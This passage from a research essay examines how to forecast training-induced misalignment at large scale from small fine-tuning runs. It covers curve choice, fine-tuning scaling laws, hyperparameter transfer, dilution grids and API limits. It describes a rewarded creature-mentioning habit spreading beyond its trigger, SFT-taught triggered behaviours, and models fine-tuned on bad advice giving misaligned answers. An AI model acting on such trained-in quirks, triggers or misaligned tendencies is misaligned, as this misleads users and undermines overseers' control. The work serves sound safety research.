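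The habit spread beyond the setting that produced it. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as goblins became more common with the prompt during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. By contrast, the triggered behaviours that researchers taught through SFT mostly appeared only when their triggers were present, often with the help of ordinary examples. A writing style is also less clearly out of place in an ordinary answer than a sudden insult, so later training is less likely to remove it.

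Reusing the models' own answers may then have spread the habit further. Developers often use answers from RL as SFT examples. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns the habit before its own RL begins, so each generation could add to the dose the next one receives. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

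OpenAI doesn't say how much of the growth came from the reward and how much from the reused answers. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It launched without the Nerdy setting and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, not to mention them.

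## Predicting large-scale effects from small runs

Most outside researchers can't train at a developer's scale, but they can fit a curve to their small runs and extend it to larger doses. This assumes that they measured dose by the quantity that drives the effect, that they picked the right kind of curve, and that the process doesn't change between the doses they tested and the one they care about. A curve can fit every small run perfectly even when one of these assumptions is false.

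### A worked example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on bad advice and measures how often it gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In this hypothetical case, the rate is 1% after 100 examples, 6% after 1,000 and 20% after 6,000. The researcher wants to predict the rate after two million examples, about 333 times the largest dose tested.

Many curves pass exactly through the last two points. Three common ones are below, with n as the number of examples.

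| Curve | Misaligned answers (%) | At 100 examples | At 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 37.5n ÷ (n + 5,250) | 0.7% | 37% |
| Straight line in log n | 6 + 18 log₁₀(n ÷ 1,000) | −12% | 65% |
| Power law | 6 × (n ÷ 1,000)⁰·⁶⁷² | 1.3% | about 990% |

The power law's prediction of 990% is impossible. With an exponent of about 0.67, the curve passes 100% at roughly 66,000 examples. If the real effect follows it up to 6,000 examples, the two must diverge at some larger dose, where the researcher has no data. The straight line gives an impossible rate of −12% at the low end, though it could still approximate the middle of an S-shaped curve. Only the saturating curve gives possible values at every dose, though it could still be wrong.

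The result at 100 examples barely separates the saturating curve from the power law. If the researcher collected 400 answers, the saturating curve predicts about three misaligned ones and the power law about five, while the observed rate of 1% corresponds to four. The researcher would need about 2,000 independent answers for an 80% chance of telling the two curves apart.

A more flexible curve shows how much depends on those few answers:

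E = A ÷ (1 + (m ÷ n)ᴮ),

where E is the rate, A is the ceiling, m is the dose that produces half of it, and B sets the steepness. The saturating curve in the table is the case where B = 1. With three adjustable numbers, this formula can pass through all three points. Given four misaligned answers out of 400 at the lowest dose, it predicts 68% at two million examples. With three it predicts 40%, and with five it predicts about 400%. One answer more or less in the cheapest run changes the forecast from moderate to impossible.

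Reinforcement learning researchers also have difficulty predicting large-scale results from short runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate against the logarithm of computation, because this proved more stable than a power law. Most of its fits leave out about the first 1,500 processor-hours. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that reliably identifying the ceiling of such a curve requires runs long enough to approach it. Most of their runs were too short, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of computation as a local approximation. An outside researcher's run on 6,000 examples is usually too short to identify the ceiling as well.

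So far the example has assumed two million *target* examples. If a developer instead mixes the original 6,000 into two million others, they make up 0.3% of the data. A rule based on the number of target examples still predicts 20% misaligned answers, while a rule that makes the effect proportional to their share predicts 0.06%. The target share was 100% in all three small runs, so they can't show which rule is right, however well a curve is fitted to them.

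### What fine-tuning scaling laws have established

A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes with model size, dataset size or the amount of computation. Researchers have used scaling laws for years to plan pretraining, and some have looked for similar laws for fine-tuning.

An early and influential one comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation, using between 8,000 and 25 million examples, and fitted

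L = A ÷ (Xᵃ × Dᵇ) + E,

where L is the loss on new text, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is another quantity such as model size. E is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and A, a and b are fitted numbers. Because X and D multiply each other, doubling the data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss whatever the size of the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit, and the errors were generally small. But the largest datasets they held out were only 11–25% bigger than the largest they had fitted (25 million examples versus 20 million, for example). Predictions for models twice as large were worse, with big errors for adapters on English–Chinese translation at 16 billion weights. They attribute this to having only four smaller models to fit and to unstable pretraining of the largest model. These checks offer little reassurance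 about a 333-fold extrapolation.

Loss fell faster with additional data under full fine-tuning than with adapters, so a dose-response curve from adapter runs may be too shallow for a developer who trains all the weights. The law's exponents also varied with the task, so researchers can't use exponents fitted to someone else's data.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on datasets that doubled in size from 200 examples to about 1.6 million. They found that the relationship between dataset size and loss changed within the range relevant here. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and followed the straight line of a power law only with larger datasets. Earlier studies missed this change because they started at around 100,000 examples.

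Their explanation is that a pretrained model already knows something about the task, so the first few hundred examples add little. They put this into the formula as a "pre-learned data size", Dₗ:

L = B ÷ (Dₗ + Dᵇ) + E.

When Dᵇ is much smaller than Dₗ, new data hardly changes the loss. When Dᵇ is much larger, the formula becomes an ordinary power law. The typical fitting error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older formula. If b = 1, the drop in loss from its starting value has the same form as the saturating curve in the worked example, with Dₗ in place of 5,250.

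Lin and colleagues wanted to choose the best model to fine-tune without training every candidate on the full dataset. Ranking the models by their results on a small subset worked badly, and the ranking sometimes correlated negatively with the true one. Their method starts with the largest subset they can train on, repeatedly halves it until the results no longer fit a straight line, and extrapolates only from the larger subsets. It picked nearly the best model with hundreds of times less computation. Extrapolation can therefore work well when researchers have enough data points to see where the straight-line trend begins, but three doses are usually too few.

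More recently, O'Neill and colleagues also found that the return on data depends heavily on the dataset. When they tripled the number of fresh examples from 5,000 to 15,000, loss fell by about 20% on one business task and 8% on another. The percentages were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, as a law that multiplies model size and data would predict. This helps researchers who can afford only small models, as long as they use the right dataset and want to predict loss. O'Neill and colleagues describe the test as a local check and don't claim a full law.

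These laws come closer to real post-training when they account for data mixtures and repeated data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the loss on each subject from small runs, counting data from other subjects towards an "effective" dataset size. To fit the formula, its researchers varied the amount of data on one subject while holding the others fixed, so that subject's amount and share changed together. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that existing laws for models that search text assume a single pass through the data, so they can't predict overfitting. Developers often repeat data too. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, DeepSeek ran SFT for two to three epochs on its R1 reasoning model.

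### Why a law for loss may not hold for behaviour

Loss is an average over thousands of tokens, usually from new examples of the same kind as the training data. A misalignment rate is the share of answers that cross a threshold, often on prompts unlike anything in training. Loss can therefore change smoothly while the rate appears to jump.

Suppose each tenfold increase in dose adds 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a misaligned answer. Starting from 0.1%, four such increases would raise the rate of misaligned answers to 0.7%, 5%, 29% and then 75%. The log-odds rise steadily, but a researcher sampling 400 answers at the lowest dose would probably see no misaligned ones. A graded measure would show the trend at much lower doses.

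Performance on real benchmarks can change irregularly as pretraining scales up. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of pretraining. As pretraining loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

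Small changes in method also altered the results. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared some training text and tasks but differed in answer choices and other details. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a regular trend in the other. On a reading test called BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other covered a wider range and did show one. Researchers who test only a few small doses could likewise see a flat line and miss a trend that a wider range would show.

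*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to model weights, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in the pretraining budget on several popular benchmarks. Some of the irregularity may therefore come from changing several things at once. But pretraining tends to improve accuracy, which is a reason to expect a simple law, and that reason doesn't apply to a side effect of fine-tuning.

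Evidence from fine-tuning suggests side effects are harder to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The results also depended on the measure, since training often made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries.

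Loss can still be useful within a fixed set-up. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for the same model, dataset and training method, runs with lower loss generally got better grades on the task. This did not hold across model families. On some tasks, Llama models reached lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse grades. Since misalignment also tends to rise as training loss falls, a researcher could predict the loss at a large dose and then predict behaviour from that loss. The prediction of behaviour from loss would need its own test, ideally on the model of interest.

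### Whether training settings transfer

A dose-response curve also depends on the learning rate and other settings, and developers often choose different settings than outsiders do. If the best settings for a small model also suited a large one, a researcher could at least compare the two models using those settings.

The evidence for SFT is encouraging. O'Neill and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for adapters on Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Using this rate for every run instead of tuning each one raised the loss by less than 0.01. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives rules for adjusting the learning rate when the adapter's rank changes and, in some configurations, for carrying a rate from adapters to full fine-tuning.

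Small runs are a much less reliable guide to larger ones in preference training. Mahadik and colleagues ran DPO on five sizes of Qwen model, varying the learning rate and β, which controls how closely the model stays to its SFT version. They tested nine of the combinations at all five sizes, so they could check whether chat test scores put those nine in the same order at each size.

The settings ranked similarly on the two smallest models, with a rank correlation of 0.70, and on the three larger models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. But every correlation between a small model and a larger one was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that did well on the small models tended to do poorly on the larger ones. For example, the combination that scored best across all benchmarks on the 1.7-billion-weight model was the worst of the nine on the 4-billion-weight model.

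Changing the data caused similar problems when Mahadik and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second preference dataset. For the smallest model, the best settings were the same on both datasets, but for the 8- and 14-billion-weight models, the best settings on the first dataset were the worst on the second. Validation loss was also a poor guide, and at the smallest size the combination with the lowest validation loss was the worst for chat.

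The exact correlations are uncertain. With nine combinations, a rank correlation weaker than about 0.7, positive or negative, could plausibly be due to chance, and several of these are weaker than that. Each combination also had only one training seed. The consistent division between small and large models is more persuasive than any single figure. The difference from SFT may come partly from using different measures, since O'Neill and colleagues chose learning rates by loss while Mahadik and colleagues compared benchmark scores.

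Short runs on the target model were better predictors. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the model's size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing the top-ranked settings at that point would have found the best combination. Researchers with a limited budget may therefore learn more from part of a run on the right model and data than from complete runs on a smaller model. However, this evidence only concerns which settings work best, so an early checkpoint could underestimate a side effect that appears late.

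### A better study design

According to earlier work cited by O'Neill and colleagues, safely fitting a scaling law takes at least about five model sizes, and a few points can't reveal a change of regime. The same caution applies to doses. A reasonable series would be 200, 600, 2,000, 6,000, 20,000 and 60,000 target examples. Each dose needs its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run hasn't been trained at the low learning rates that usually end a short run.

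Researchers should fit the curves without the largest dose and record each curve's prediction for that dose. In the worked example, the saturating curve predicts 34% at 60,000 examples, the straight line 38% and the power law 94%. A run at that dose would easily rule out the power law, but it would take about 1,500 answers to distinguish the other two. At 600,000 examples, those two predict 37% and 56%, which a few hundred answers could distinguish. If several curves still fit the data, the forecast should be the range of their predictions.

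A researcher can separate the effects of the number of target examples and their share of the training data by varying both in a grid. Each entry below is the total number of examples in one run.

| Target examples | 100% share | 10% share | 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 6,000,000 |

The effect stays constant along each row if only count matters, and down each column if only share matters. The first eight runs, in order of size, use about 1.4 million examples in total, or 4.2 million with three seeds each. The larger figure is less than a sixth of the 27 million examples used in SFT for Amazon's Rufus-Air model, although the cost also depends on example length.

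Diluted runs take more steps, so the grid needs a control that trains on the target examples alone for the same number of steps. It also needs two kinds of added data, one unrelated to the behaviour and one that shows the opposite behaviour in similar situations. Some test questions should resemble the target examples, since dilution can confine a behaviour to that context without removing it.

A report of each run should give the batch size, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and number of tokens the loss was computed on. These can greatly change how the run compares with a developer's training. Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air with batches of 4,096 sequences, so three passes over nine million examples took about 6,600 steps if each sequence held one example. That is only about four times as many steps as Ouyang and colleagues' GPT-4o runs took.

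*Several seeds.* More test answers can't make up for having only one trained model. If the true rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation s, and the researcher collects k answers from each of r models, the standard error of the average rate p is roughly

√[(s² + p(1 − p) ÷ k) ÷ r].

If the rate is 20% and the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points, the standard error for one seed with 400 answers is 5.4 points. Collecting ten times as many answers from that model reduces it only to 5.0, while training three models and collecting 400 answers from each reduces it to 3.1. Zhang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues trained three times at each dataset size, with a different random subset each time. Using different subsets also reduces the risk that a few unusual examples determine the result.

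After measuring the effect, researchers should train each model further on unrelated, harmless data and test it several times along the way. Using 1, 10 and 100 times as much harmless data as target data would show whether the loss of the behaviour slows down or continues. It would also help to train on the same target and harmless data mixed together, because the difference between the two results isolates the effect of order.

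Researchers should also report which model wrote the benign answers, because this can change their effect considerably. In the mixing experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, the model's own answers restored its science score, but Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts didn't. Researchers should check general abilities after this phase as well, so that they don't mistake a damaged model for one that has lost the behaviour.

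Researchers should then test the forecast in at least one complete post-training run, which open recipes make possible. They could add the 6,000 target examples to Olmo 3's two million examples or to Rufus-Air's nine million. With Rufus-Air, a batch of 4,096 would contain about three target examples. A second run without the target examples would serve as the control. Both models should then go through preference tuning and reinforcement learning, with tests after each stage.

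The Rufus-Air version would be very expensive. The Olmo data is more practical because researchers can use it to train much smaller models, as Mahadik and colleagues did. A success there would validate the method for that recipe and model, but it wouldn't prove that the same curve applies to GPT-4o. A failure would be a strong reason to distrust similar forecasts elsewhere.

### What researchers can do through an API

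API customers can carry out much of this design, at least until OpenAI's service closes. They can run separate jobs with different numbers and shares of target examples, and repeat them with different seeds. They can also add a later benign phase, because OpenAI lets them chain jobs.

| Part of the design | OpenAI's API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Several doses | Yes, as separate jobs | Yes |
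| Tests during an epoch | No | Yes, at any step |
| Count and share varied separately | Yes, within cost limits | Yes |
| Steps and learning rate | Partly | Yes, with full control |
| Later benign SFT | Yes, as a second job | Yes |
| Target examples added before the original post-training | No | Yes, if the developer released the base model |
| Full-size check | Not on the original recipe | Yes, if the developer released the recipe |

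The main obstacle to studying dose is that OpenAI saves checkpoints only at the ends of epochs. Extra epochs produce more checkpoints, but these show the effect of repeating examples rather than adding new ones. Running separate one-epoch jobs of increasing size avoids this problem but costs more. Researchers should also report any runs that OpenAI's safety checks block, because leaving them out would make the top of the dose-response curve look flatter than it is.

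A second API job is also a limited imitation of later post-training, because supervised fine-tuning on harmless conversations differs from a developer's long sequence of reinforcement learning stages. Researchers can run such stages themselves on open-weight models, but this limits them to the models that developers have released.

Only the developer of a closed model can add target examples to the original SFT mix and track their effects through every later stage. The developer could do this for an outside group without releasing the weights or the rest of the data. It would train models with the group's examples at several shares of the mix, along with a control, and return test scores from after SFT and from the finished model. Even two or three such results near two million examples would narrow the forecast far more than another dozen runs below 6,000.
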